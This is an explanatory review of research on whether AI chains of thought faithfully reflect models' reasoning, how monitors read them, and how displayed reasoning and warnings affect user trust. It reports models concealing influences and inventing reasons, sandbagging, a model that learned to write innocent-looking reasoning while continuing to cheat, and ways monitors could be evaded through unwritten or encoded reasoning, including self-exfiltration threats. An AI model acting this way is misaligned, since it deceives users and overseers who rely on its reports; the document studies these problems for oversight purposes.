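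A further experiment split the hint's effect into two parts. To measure the part that passes through the chain, they gave the model the original question, without the hint, together with the chain it had written when the hint was there. To measure the part that bypasses the chain, they gave it the hinted question with the chain it had written before seeing the hint. If *x* is the question, *c* the chain, the subscript *h* marks the hinted version and *P* is the probability of the hinted answer, the two effects are the averages of

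$$\text{through the chain: } P(x, c_h) - P(x, c) \qquad \text{around the chain: } P(x_h, c) - P(x, c)$$

When the hint was the professor's opinion, its effect through the chain of thought was clearly above zero for all three small models on every task. The hint changed the written argument, which then pushed the model toward the hinted answer. When the hint was an answer key in the metadata, more of its effect bypassed the chain of thought, which looks more like the model deciding on an answer and then justifying it.

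This is good evidence that a chain of thought can affect the answer even when it doesn't mention the hint. It is weaker evidence that the chain adequately explains the answer. Faithfulness as defined by Barez and colleagues includes naming the critical causes, and a reader of a slanted argument for option C still doesn't learn that a professor's opinion slanted it. Zaman and Srivastava themselves accept the cue test as a measure of whether a model reports a known influence. Developers could resolve much of the dispute by calling the result a hint-acknowledgement rate.

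Zaman and Srivastava's other main argument is less convincing. They sampled each question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* chains would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor's opinion, it approached 90% at *k* = 16, which they take as a sign that the model could report the hint but often ran out of room. But if every chain had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 chains would include at least one mention about 90% of the time, and a user normally sees one chain. They reply that random mentions would not explain why the curve stayed nearly flat for other hints, but random mentions would also produce a nearly flat curve if the chance per chain for those hints were close to zero.

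Models may sometimes leave out the hint simply because restating it would do little to help them reach an answer. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* points out that models often answer these questions in under 500 tokens. They are unlikely to lose track of the hint in so few tokens.

### Planting a thought and asking about it

Hao and colleagues inserted the influence into the chain of thought itself, then tested whether the model's later explanation of its answer would mention it. They wrote 50 requests for lists in which one item nearly always appears. For example, when asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, the models' lists included Einstein more than 99% of the time. The researchers then started the model's chain of thought with a sentence telling it to leave Einstein out, and the model continued from there. One version of the sentence gave a plausible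 reason, that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name, and an extreme version gave hatred of humans. The researchers then asked the model, "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?"

| Model | Item still listed: extreme | Item still listed: plausible | Reason disclosed: extreme | Reason disclosed: plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
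| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The first two columns show that the text in a chain can control the answer. The last two show that a model can later explain its answer without mentioning a reason written in its own chain. The models usually gave a different reason, such as covering a range of fields. A reply counted as disclosure only if it restated the planted reason and presented it as the model's own.

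The disclosure rates for plausible reasons may be too low. The paper states in one place that the follow-up question went only to responses that dropped the item, and in another that it went to all 30,000 responses with a planted thought. If it went to all of them, the denominator for DeepSeek-R1's 35.3% includes many lists that still contained the item and had no omission to explain. Among the lists that dropped it, the rate could be as high as 63%. The same adjustment raises the rate for extreme reasons only from 5.1% to about 7%. With extreme reasons, however, a model may avoid repeating the planted sentence simply because it was trained not to produce hateful text.

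A developer who runs this test also has to keep the earlier chain in the model's input for the follow-up question. Some chat systems remove old reasoning between turns, so the model can't use it to answer. The test is directly relevant to any product that invites users to ask "why did you say that?", but it doesn't show whether the chains a model writes unaided are faithful.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

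An explanation of a decision should help someone predict similar decisions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) turned this into a test by having people read a model's explanation and predict the model's answers to new questions. Readers can often guess those answers without an explanation, so later studies, such as *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), compare predictions made with and without one.

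Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran the comparison on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about cases from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answers. The researchers paired each case with a real one from the same dataset that differed in at most two details, for 7,000 pairs in all. Five other models then predicted the answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

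$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the gain is 10 points out of a possible 30, a score of 33%. A negative score means that the explanations made the predictors less accurate.

All 18 models scored above zero, between 11.0% and 36.5%. Scores varied more by subject than by model, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. The explanations raised plain accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The conclusions held when the researchers used chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users.

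Most of that value came from reasoning that another capable model could supply, rather than from self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a different family's model that had given the same answer. The replacements still scored 28% to 33%, depending on the family, and the models' own explanations beat them by only 1.7 to 4.3 points. That advantage was consistent, so the models do seem to reveal something about themselves that an outsider would miss.

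Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it kept going or four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to keep going, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Neither chain of thought alone would have revealed this inconsistency, and the prompts contained no hint.

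Hints changed at least a fifth of every model's answers in *Lie to Me*, so Mayne and colleagues' further claim that cue tests are losing their value because hints rarely mislead newer models seems too strong. Still, the prediction test has the advantage that it doesn't depend on tricking the model.

The score's main weakness is that a false explanation can still predict the model's answers well. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carries the 1 predicts the right total for any sum, so testing it on altered sums, however many, would not show that the claim is false. The score also averages ordinary cases in which the model had no obvious reason to mislead, and Mayne and colleagues warn that it may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. Extending the score from yes-or-no answers to free text remains an open problem.

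### Inspecting the network's activations

Barez and colleagues say that when a model takes a shortcut but writes a coherent chain of reasoning, only examining the inside of the network can reveal the mismatch. The graphs used to study how a model adds 36 + 59 can reveal it, but they take a long time to make.

The *logit lens*, which takes less compute, translates the activity at a middle layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. Zaman and Srivastava applied it to chains that never mentioned the professor. Words related to the hint still appeared among the five most likely words at some layers, often near the word "answer", after "however", or at the start of a numbered step. This shows that the hint was active while the model wrote those parts, but not that it changed the answer, so they also measured the hint's effect through the chain.

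*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares two runs of the same question, one where the model answers directly and one where it first writes a chain of reasoning. The chain counts as faithful if the same internal features drive both answers. The paper states that this measures the reuse of features and does not settle whether the chain is faithful. That caution is justified because, on a hard problem, the chain lets the model do what it couldn't do in one pass, so an accurate chain might well rely on different features.

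Researchers can also look for signs of dishonesty. Hao and colleagues compared the internal patterns associated with flattery, malice and dishonesty in Qwen3-8B with the model's activity while it invented reasons for leaving out Einstein and the rest. The activity matched the flattery pattern most strongly, with a peak correlation of 0.56 across 50 requests, compared with a peak of 0.41 for dishonesty. The main results don't include comparable figures for truthful explanations. The flattery pattern might be just as active whenever the model politely answers a question about its own work, so the result is weak evidence that the model was concealing anything.

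## What the test results allow a developer to claim

A disclosure can mislead by making stated reasoning sound either useless or reliable. A notice saying that the chain of thought doesn't affect the answer would be false for DeepSeek R1, which usually left Einstein off its list after researchers inserted a reason to do so into its chain. But when a hint changes the answer and the chain doesn't mention it, presenting the chain as the model's real reasons would also be false. Researchers disagree about how much a developer can say between these extremes.

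### The case against calling it an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not an explanation until someone has validated it, partly because a transformer can follow several routes at once, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it added 36 and 59. A chain of thought is a single sequence of sentences that describes at most one of these routes, so it can leave out causes even if every line is true. They acknowledge that much of this evidence comes from small models, but they expect the mismatch to persist in larger ones because the basic design is the same.

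Better training seems unlikely to close the gap between a model's stated reasoning and what caused its answer. One attempt to penalise inconsistent explanations only partly worked, and on complex problems the models often went back to plausible explanations that didn't reflect the real cause. Models trained to reason at length do better, but not well enough to rely on. In one comparison, DeepSeek R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, and the older DeepSeek-V3 did so 7% of the time. Training can also make things worse. When researchers rewarded a model for reasoning that a monitor approved of, it learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and kept cheating.

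Misplaced trust in a model's stated reasoning can cause harm. In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, and the chain of thought reads "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who believe the chain of thought will look for the wrong fault.

Barez and colleagues argue that this standard is not too strict, even though people also give inaccurate reasons for their decisions. In critical fields, others can check a person's reasons against documents, but users often use chains of thought without any such check. The paper adds that training can push a model to leave its aims out of the text, and that engineers may inspect a network in ways nobody may inspect a person.

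The paper treats some failures as more serious than others. A chain of thought that rationalises a biased answer is "actively misleading". If the model silently corrects an error, the chain is still partly useful, because the answer is right even though the written steps are wrong. A chain that omits a shortcut is "lossy, not false", and a developer can use it after validation. The paper recommends that people keep using chains of thought for communication and monitoring.

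### A survey of 1,000 papers

To find out how often researchers rely on chains being faithful, Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent preprints, up to June 2025, that mentioned chain-of-thought reasoning in the abstract and ran to at least eight pages. GPT-4o read excerpts from each and assigned one of five levels:

- **L0:** the paper makes no claim that the chain makes the model interpretable.
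- **L1:** it makes the claim only as framing, such as an adjective in the abstract.
- **L2:** it shows the chain to people as an explanation, but its methods and main claims don't depend on that.
- **L3:** its method depends on the chain being a valid account of the model's process, for example because the researchers diagnose errors by reading it.
- **L4:** it relies on the chain for safety, for example to detect deception or to argue that a system is fit to deploy.

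Of the papers, 18.6% were at L3 and 3.1% at L4, so 21.7% depended on faithful reasoning. That share didn't decline over the period. Another 15.2% of the papers were at L2.

The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers (40%), and in autonomous robots, which include self-driving cars, at 14 of 37 (38%). In law and finance it was 3 of 13 (23%), a sample so small that the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 50%. An earlier version of the paper, *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025), gave almost 25% overall and 63% for autonomous systems. The newer figures replace these, though some later work still quotes the 25%.

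The overall figure is probably too high. One of the researchers classified 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and the two agreed to within one level on 80%. The false positive rate was 14.3%, counting only papers that the researcher put at L0 or L1 and GPT-4o put at L3 or L4. Including papers that the researcher put at L2, GPT-4o gave L3 or L4 to 10 papers that the researcher placed lower. If the sample resembled the full set, GPT-4o would have put about 22 of the 100 at L3 or L4, so the true share could be nearer 12%, unless GPT-4o also missed some papers that belonged there. Most of the disputed papers used chains inside a method, for example as a reward signal, without explicitly claiming that the chains were interpretable. GPT-4o's instructions listed rewarding individual reasoning steps as an example of L3, so part of the disagreement is about the definition of L3.

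### The working-memory argument

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, took the opposing position in an August 2025 post, arguing that a chain of thought can be very informative without being fully faithful. As Barez and colleagues summarise the argument, a reasonable explanation of a correct answer can be valuable even if the model reached the answer another way, and on challenging tasks the chain of thought is part of the computation.

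Korbak and colleagues give the most detailed argument that a model must write down some of its reasoning on hard tasks. A transformer can get a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing it down and reading it on a later pass, so a long calculation has to leave intermediate results in the text. The most severe kinds of misbehaviour, such as sabotage or a model copying itself out of a company's servers, probably take long planning, so some of the plan should appear in the text too.

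This helps a monitor only if the model doesn't write in a private code. Models first learn to write by imitating human text, and so far they have mostly kept using words with their ordinary meanings. Korbak and colleagues use the term "externalized reasoning property" to mean that, on sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain as working memory, and that people can understand that chain by default.

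Another reason to expect candour in the chain of thought is that reasoning training usually scores only the final answer. Training therefore does less to make the chain look good than the answer, and the chain may reveal an intention that would have been penalised in the answer.

Korbak and colleagues themselves describe limits to the argument. A model might write down only the harmless part of its reasoning. Some serious harms may need little reasoning, and their number will grow as models learn to do more in a single pass.

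An essay by the blogger nostalgebraist, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), raises another objection to tests that corrupt the chain of thought. If an experimenter took control of your voice, made you say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and then let you finish the sentence "The language most commonly spoken in Paris is", you would fail the test by saying "French", because your answer wouldn't follow from "your" reasoning. A model that ignores a planted error may likewise be using correct information it learned in training. The essay also points out that other interpretability methods have a similar problem, since networks often compensate when researchers alter an internal component, yet researchers still use those methods.

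### How much models can do without writing

If models need their written reasoning as working memory, they should do much worse without it. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested this on 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, using 43 benchmarks. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning first. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes.

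That length has doubled roughly every 373 days (95% interval 167 to 691). For software tasks, where models may write out their reasoning, the doubling time is 182 days. Ward and colleagues conclude that most of the gains since GPT-4 came from written reasoning, which fits the argument. The three-minute figure is rough, partly because Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the human times for some benchmarks.

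Three minutes of unwritten reasoning is probably too little for a complex long-term plan. It may be enough to decide whether to comply with an instruction, or whether a situation looks like a test. If the trend continues, models could do about 25 minutes of it by 2030. The study measures a lower bound on what a model could hide, because a model might also encode reasoning in innocent-looking text. It doesn't show that any model does so.

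### Why OpenAI tracks monitorability

In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI focuses on monitorability because it considers faithfulness too strict a requirement for a safety measure and "operationally hard or impossible to measure". For example, a model doing long multiplication may skip the line 2 × 2 = 4 because it has memorized the result. Its chain of thought is then not fully faithful, but a monitor that has also memorized the result can easily follow the working. OpenAI cares about faithfulness only to the extent that it affects what a monitor can detect.

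The first reason is convincing for a company looking for sabotage. The second is less convincing, because monitorability is hard to measure too. OpenAI's tests include some for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. During one training run, the monitor's score on these tests appeared to fall. Guan and colleagues traced the drop to noise. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so the monitor was scored down for failing to detect something that wasn't happening. They now use 60% of the runs on each question to decide whether the intervention has a real effect, and score the monitor on the rest. Under this rule, the later stages of training had too few usable questions to report a score.

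A monitor can also fail when the chain contains the information it needs. For example, a panel of three OpenAI models accepted the false claim about null characters. In Li and colleagues' full test, the panel's verdict on one model's security analyses matched the human label in 42% of cases, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched in 53%. Davies and Bearman warn that a model can do well on every measure of chain quality and still evade monitors. A developer therefore has to test the monitor itself.

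### Predicting what a model does without learning why

A monitor can be accurate without revealing the reason for an answer. Li and colleagues used a monitor to spot answers swayed by a professor's hint, and it was right in all 22 test cases, but it didn't need the chain of thought to do this. Most of the chains (73%) mentioned the professor. However, seven attempts to find where in the network the hint took effect failed, so it remains unclear whether the chains described that effect correctly.

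For some purposes, the reason a model gave an answer matters more than the answer itself. A wrong answer on a test of dangerous capabilities is harmless in itself, but alarming if the model gave it deliberately. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, therefore asked whether a model's chain of thought reveals what influenced its answer when the model couldn't have reached that answer without writing out its reasoning.

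They used hard classification tasks, one of which was to diagnose thyroid disease from a patient's record. They ran each case many times with and without one attribute, such as the patient's sex. If *p*₁ is the share of correct diagnoses with the attribute and *p*₀ the share without it, the attribute must have influenced at least this fraction of the correct answers:

$$R = \frac{\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0)}{p_1}$$

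Suppose the model is right in 50% of runs when the record gives the patient's sex and in 40% when it doesn't. Then sex influenced at least a fifth of the correct diagnoses in the first group, and at least a fifth of the chains of thought behind those diagnoses should say so. To make sure that the chain of thought was necessary, the test included only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without one.

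On the medical task, sex influenced at least 19% of such answers, and another clinical attribute at least 24%. The chains almost never mentioned either influence. These results show that a chain can be essential to an answer and still omit something that affected it. They aren't evidence of discrimination, because sex can be a legitimate clue in a diagnosis. The four models came from the open-weight Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, so larger commercial models may behave differently.

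This may be because the model needs the chain for only part of the task. It might have to write out its work to convert the laboratory values into familiar units, then account for the patient's age or sex in a single pass. Bürger and colleagues also found chains that omitted the attribute when the model couldn't handle it separately from the written work. They expect chains to be reliable only when the model has to spend many consecutive passes mainly on what a monitor is looking for. An earlier experiment by Emmons, Jenner and colleagues probably met this condition, and monitoring in it was perfect or nearly perfect.

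This largely reconciles the two positions. The working-memory argument supports claims about long plans, which are mostly what a developer watching for sabotage needs. It is much less useful to a patient or loan applicant who wants to know whether one fact about them changed the decision, because the model may need only a single forward pass to use that fact.

### How latent reasoning weakens the argument

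The working-memory argument holds only while long reasoning has to pass through readable text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the longest chain of computation a model can perform between readable points, which they call opaque serial depth. For a standard transformer with *L* layers, internal width *D* and a text of *T* tokens, this depth grows in proportion to *L*(log *T* + log *D*), so doubling the length of the text barely changes it. For a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from token to token, the depth grows with (*L* + *T*) log *D*, roughly in proportion to *T* when the text is long. A latent-reasoning model that took 1,000 steps without writing anything would have about 1,000 times the depth of one pass.

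The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a text model related to Google's Gemma 4, refines its output over repeated steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at up to 28.6 times that of the comparable Gemma 4 model if people can't read the intermediate states, and 1.1 times if they can.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding which points count as readable. Roughly, a point counts if the model learned to produce human-understandable output there, and nobody has since added new kinds of output or changed how the model interprets them. A developer can apply the rule before training starts. By this measure, the depth of open-weight models has grown slowly. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within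 a factor of two of GPT-4's.

Low depth supports the claim that a model can't do much serial reasoning outside its visible text. It doesn't show that the text is accurate or even legible, because the measure, by design, doesn't account for ordinary training that could make the chain of thought unreadable. If depth were high, the developer could no longer rely on the working-memory argument, but some oversight might still be possible. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes an experiment in which probes of a model's internal states detected misaligned reasoning even though its output looked fine.

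### Sentences a developer may write

Li and colleagues suggest splitting a claim into links, which run from the computation to the chain of thought, from the chain to the answer, and from both to the monitor's verdict. For each link the claim needs, the developer records whether it is supported, unsupported or assumed. The developer can't make the claim if any of those links is unsupported, and can make it only conditionally if any is assumed.

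The table applies this approach to sentences a developer might want to publish. In the rows based on test results, "text" means the raw chain, unless the developer has also tested its summaries. The prediction row refers to AI models because the large recent study used models, not people, as predictors. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses the same kind of prediction test for faithfulness and a separate test for whether a monitor can spot an influence, so each test has its own row.

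| Sentence | Evidence it needs | May a developer write it? |
|---|---|---|
| "This text may help you check the answer." | Steps that the reader can verify independently | Yes, where readers have the means to check |
| "The model wrote this text before it answered." | The product's design; the text must be the raw chain | Yes, but not of a summary |
| "When a planted hint changed the answer, the text mentioned the hint in X% of cases." | A cue test, with the grader's error rates | Yes, for the hints tested |
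| "On tasks like these, changing the text often changes the answer." | Tests that delete or corrupt steps | Yes, for the tasks tested |
| "The model can rarely do tasks like these without writing out steps." | The same tasks with written reasoning blocked | Yes, but other causes may be missing from the text |
| "The text helped other AI models predict this model's answers to similar questions." | A prediction test with and without the text | Yes, as an average |
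| "Our monitor caught X% of cases of this behaviour, with Y% false alarms." | New cases, and a comparison with a monitor that can't see the chain | Yes, for that monitor and behaviour |
| "The text doesn't mention the patient's sex, so sex played no part." | Proof that the text never omits such an influence | **No current test supports this** |
| "If the model were planning something dangerous, we would see it in the text." | Proof that the model can't plan it unseen or disguise it, and that the monitor would notice | **No current test supports this** |
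| "This text gives every important reason for the answer." | A complete account of the causes of that answer | **No current test supports this** |
| "This is why the model decided." | The same, plus proof that the text correctly describes how those causes led to the answer | **No current test supports this for answers in general**; inspecting the network can support part of it for a single answer |

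## Telling users: how people read displayed reasoning and what a notice can do

Even a carefully worded disclosure can fail if people read more into displayed reasoning than the developer claims. Most users look at the reasoning to decide whether the answer is right, and seeing it tends to make them accept more answers. Whether that helps or harms them depends on how many of those additional answers are right.

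### How much convincing reasoning should raise trust

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and gives convincing reasoning for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 800 are right, and 760 of those come with convincing reasoning. So do 180 of the 200 wrong answers. When a user finds the reasoning convincing, the answer therefore has an 81% chance of being right (760 out of 940), barely more than the 80% the user could have assumed without reading the reasoning.

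Now suppose convincing reasoning accompanies only 40% of the wrong answers. The user is then looking at one of 840 answers, and the chance that it is right rises to about 90%. If *a* is the model's accuracy, and *c*<sub>R</sub> and *c*<sub>W</sub> are the shares of right and wrong answers that come with convincing reasoning, the general formula is

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{convincing}) = \frac{a\,c_R}{a\,c_R + (1-a)\,c_W}$$

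Unconvincing reasoning is informative too. In the first case, it accompanies 40 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so an answer with unconvincing reasoning has a 67% chance of being right. In the second case, it accompanies 40 right answers and 120 wrong ones, so the chance is 25%.

An informed user's trust should change by about these amounts. Users can't tell from their own reading which case they are in, because they rarely learn how many of the arguments that convinced them led to wrong answers. The developer can find out by grading a set of answers, showing them with their reasoning to people who don't know the solutions, and counting how often the reasoning convinces those people when the answer is right and when it is wrong. A useful notice includes the result. Neither rate depends on whether the reasoning is faithful, so the developer has to test that separately.

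### Experiments with right and wrong answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured something close to these two rates. They showed each of 125 high school graduates eight answers by DeepSeek R1 to hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of the answers were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an argument but generally not enough to solve the problems, and they earned a bonus for every answer they judged correctly. Each group of 25 saw something different alongside the answer.

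| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Raw chain | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against, written afterwards | 67.7% | 46.9% |

When shown the raw chain, people accepted many more right answers and about as many wrong ones as before. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that raw chains make people accept answers whether or not they are right. That conclusion fits the one-sided argument better, since people shown that argument accepted more right answers and more wrong ones. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when shown both sides, but each percentage rests on about 100 judgements, so a gap of seven points could easily be chance.

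None of the displays came near the more favourable case in the calculation. If these rates held for a model that is right 80% of the time, an accepted answer would be right about 82% of the time with nothing shown and 85% with the raw chain or the two-sided argument.

Palod and colleagues also asked whether the text helped participants understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments and only 56.5% of the raw chains. A different model had written those arguments after the fact, so the text that readers rated highest had played no part in producing the answer. In an earlier study by Sharma and colleagues, which the paper cites, people who saw responses one at a time rated those with unfaithful explanations as no less trustworthy than those with genuine ones. Developers therefore can't expect users to notice unfaithful explanations on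 their own.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. The researchers gave 308 US adults factual questions with two options, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain more water, along with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. With an explanation, agreement rose from 67.2% to 78.2% for right answers and from 78.2% to 82.8% for wrong ones. People agreed more often with the wrong answers even without explanations because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. ChatGPT wrote the explanations as arguments for answers it had been given, so they resemble self-explanations more than raw chains of thought.

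Clickable sources without an explanation worked better, raising agreement with right answers to 73.4% and lowering agreement with wrong ones to 68.2%. Adding an explanation brought agreement with wrong answers back up to 76.9%. Participants clicked a source only about a quarter of the time.

Seeing a model's reasoning can also lead people to set aside information the model lacks. In Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, 752 people played hiring managers. They judged 40 candidates, deciding on each one first alone and then again after seeing an AI recommendation. For the last 20 candidates, they also had a personality fit score that the researchers told them the AI did not have. In their final decisions on these 20, participants who saw no reasoning agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% for those who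 saw brief reasoning and 81.7% for those who saw a longer version.

The personality score improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points for people who saw no reasoning, but by only 16.2 points with brief reasoning and 15.0 with the longer version. Some of that difference may arise because reasoning had already slightly improved accuracy in the first 20 rounds, when the AI had all the information the participants had. The rise in agreement is harder to explain this way. Patients using a medical chatbot often have information the chatbot lacks too, such as an allergy or a second medicine they left out of the question.

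### Errors that readers catch and errors they miss

Other experiments found clear benefits from showing the steps. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, recruited 50 people in university classes and gave them solutions by GPT-5 in six formats, some with a planted error. Participants identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time with plain step-by-step text, compared with 60.0% with a direct answer. Plain text also led to the fewest false alarms, with participants flagging 7.7% of the flawless solutions.

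They liked a different format best, one that sets out a plan and then carries it out. With that format, they found only 57.1% of the errors and flagged 19.2% of the flawless solutions. Each percentage comes from fewer than 50 trials, but the gap is large enough to suggest that developers shouldn't choose a format by asking users which one they like.

*LLM4Trust* (2026) also reports a benefit. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions about how far to trust someone or something, and step-by-step explanations from a model raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. These averages don't separate out the cases in which the model was wrong, so they can't show whether people would have resisted a bad explanation. The literature review in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) reports that highlighting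 parts of a chain of thought can help people recognise right answers but can also make wrong ones more persuasive.

Much seems to depend on whether the error is visible in the text. Lim and colleagues planted miscalculations and false premises, which a careful reader can spot. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) also included omissions. Each of its 800 participants read one AI judgement of a moral scenario with a picture and said whether the reasoning contained an error.

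| Reasoning shown | Readers who reported an error | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Even when there was no error, 15.5% of readers reported one, so the missing step raised the rate by only 24 percentage points. Confident words such as "definitely" and "obvious" cut the odds that a reader would report an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, and did not change readers' trust.

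Park's readers could compare the reasoning with the picture and notice that something was missing. But if a patient's sex swayed a diagnosis and the reasoning didn't mention it, the patient would find no gap in the argument. Barez and colleagues point out that a reader can catch a silently corrected error, because the steps contradict each other, but not a shortcut hidden behind coherent reasoning. A notice can therefore sensibly ask people to look for contradictions, but asking them to judge whether the reasoning is complete would be futile.

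### Warnings and expressed uncertainty

The most familiar warning had no detectable effect in a randomised trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. They gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, the students read advice attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other. With a prominent warning, 15.9% switched, compared with 15.3% without it.

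The trial is weaker evidence against warnings than its title suggests. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, which is consistent with a sizeable effect in either direction. Few students followed the advice, so there was little overtrust to correct. Each case also fitted both diagnoses, so switching between them wasn't necessarily a mistake.

More detailed warnings lower trust. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared that generic line with a series of cards, each describing one risk with an example of a bad answer. The 500 participants rated their trust in AI for health information from 1 to 5. The average was 3.13 with the generic line and 2.73 with the cards, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health risks lowered trust by 0.26 standard deviations more than cards about general AI risks. Explaining why AI systems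 make such errors had a smaller effect that wasn't statistically significant.

The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could be chance. People who knew more about AI gained confidence from the cards, while people who didn't enjoy analytical thinking lost some. The experiment didn't test whether participants later accepted fewer wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether their lower trust was better informed. A five-second delay and questions on each card also kept participants' attention on the cards, and few products could do the same.

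Bo, Wan and Anderson measured reliance in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024). Their 400 participants got advice from a language model as they solved law-school admission puzzles and estimated quantities, such as the number of chickpeas in a picture. Some saw a disclaimer, some saw uncertain words highlighted, and some got advice that implied the answer without stating it. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, these changes reduced overreliance but did not improve appropriate reliance, which suggests that people also rejected more good advice.

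Kim and colleagues' review of earlier experiments found that some ways of expressing uncertainty helped people rely on models appropriately and others didn't. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking individual uncertain words made people agree with the AI more, without helping them detect errors. Marking uncertain relations within the answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less, seemingly because they treated the marks as a substitute for checking.

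*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers adjusted the wording of explanations to match the model's internal confidence. This narrowed the gap between the model's perceived and actual accuracy. But adding "I'm not certain" to every answer would not help users decide which answers to doubt.

Training users doesn't remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those whose ChatGPT advice contained planted errors still scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received sound advice. A short notice is unlikely to do more than the course did.

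### Why notices fail, and what works better

A warning works only if people notice it, understand it, and see that it applies to what they are doing. People often don't notice standard wording. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) cites research on financial disclosures which suggests that people overlook the standard warning and go by how confident or authoritative the source seems.

A second weakness is that a general notice like "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every answer, so it gives users no reason to check a particular one. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions they reviewed. In one of the studies, such measures made people more sceptical of AI overall but didn't reduce the influence of a specific false claim.

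People also stop noticing warnings they see every day. Bo and colleagues put the same disclaimer on all their advice, as ChatGPT does, and doubted that its effect would last in long-term use. Most of the experiments here lasted only about half an hour, too short to test this, so their results for warnings are probably too favourable.

Some people may even take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty. One of Todkar's 52 respondents felt more confident in the information because the AI seemed aware of its limits. This is weak evidence, and the study's main measure is doubtful because participants who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, only slightly below the 3.40 from those who saw one in bold. Zhou and colleagues cite a firmer finding of the same kind, that certification raised people's trust in an AI system before they used it and made them less vigilant. A developer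 that advertises that it shows the model's reasoning could have the same effect.

Notices seem to work better when they are specific and tell people how to respond. Zhou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers in which messages that appeal to fear were more effective when they also explained how to respond to the danger. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task.

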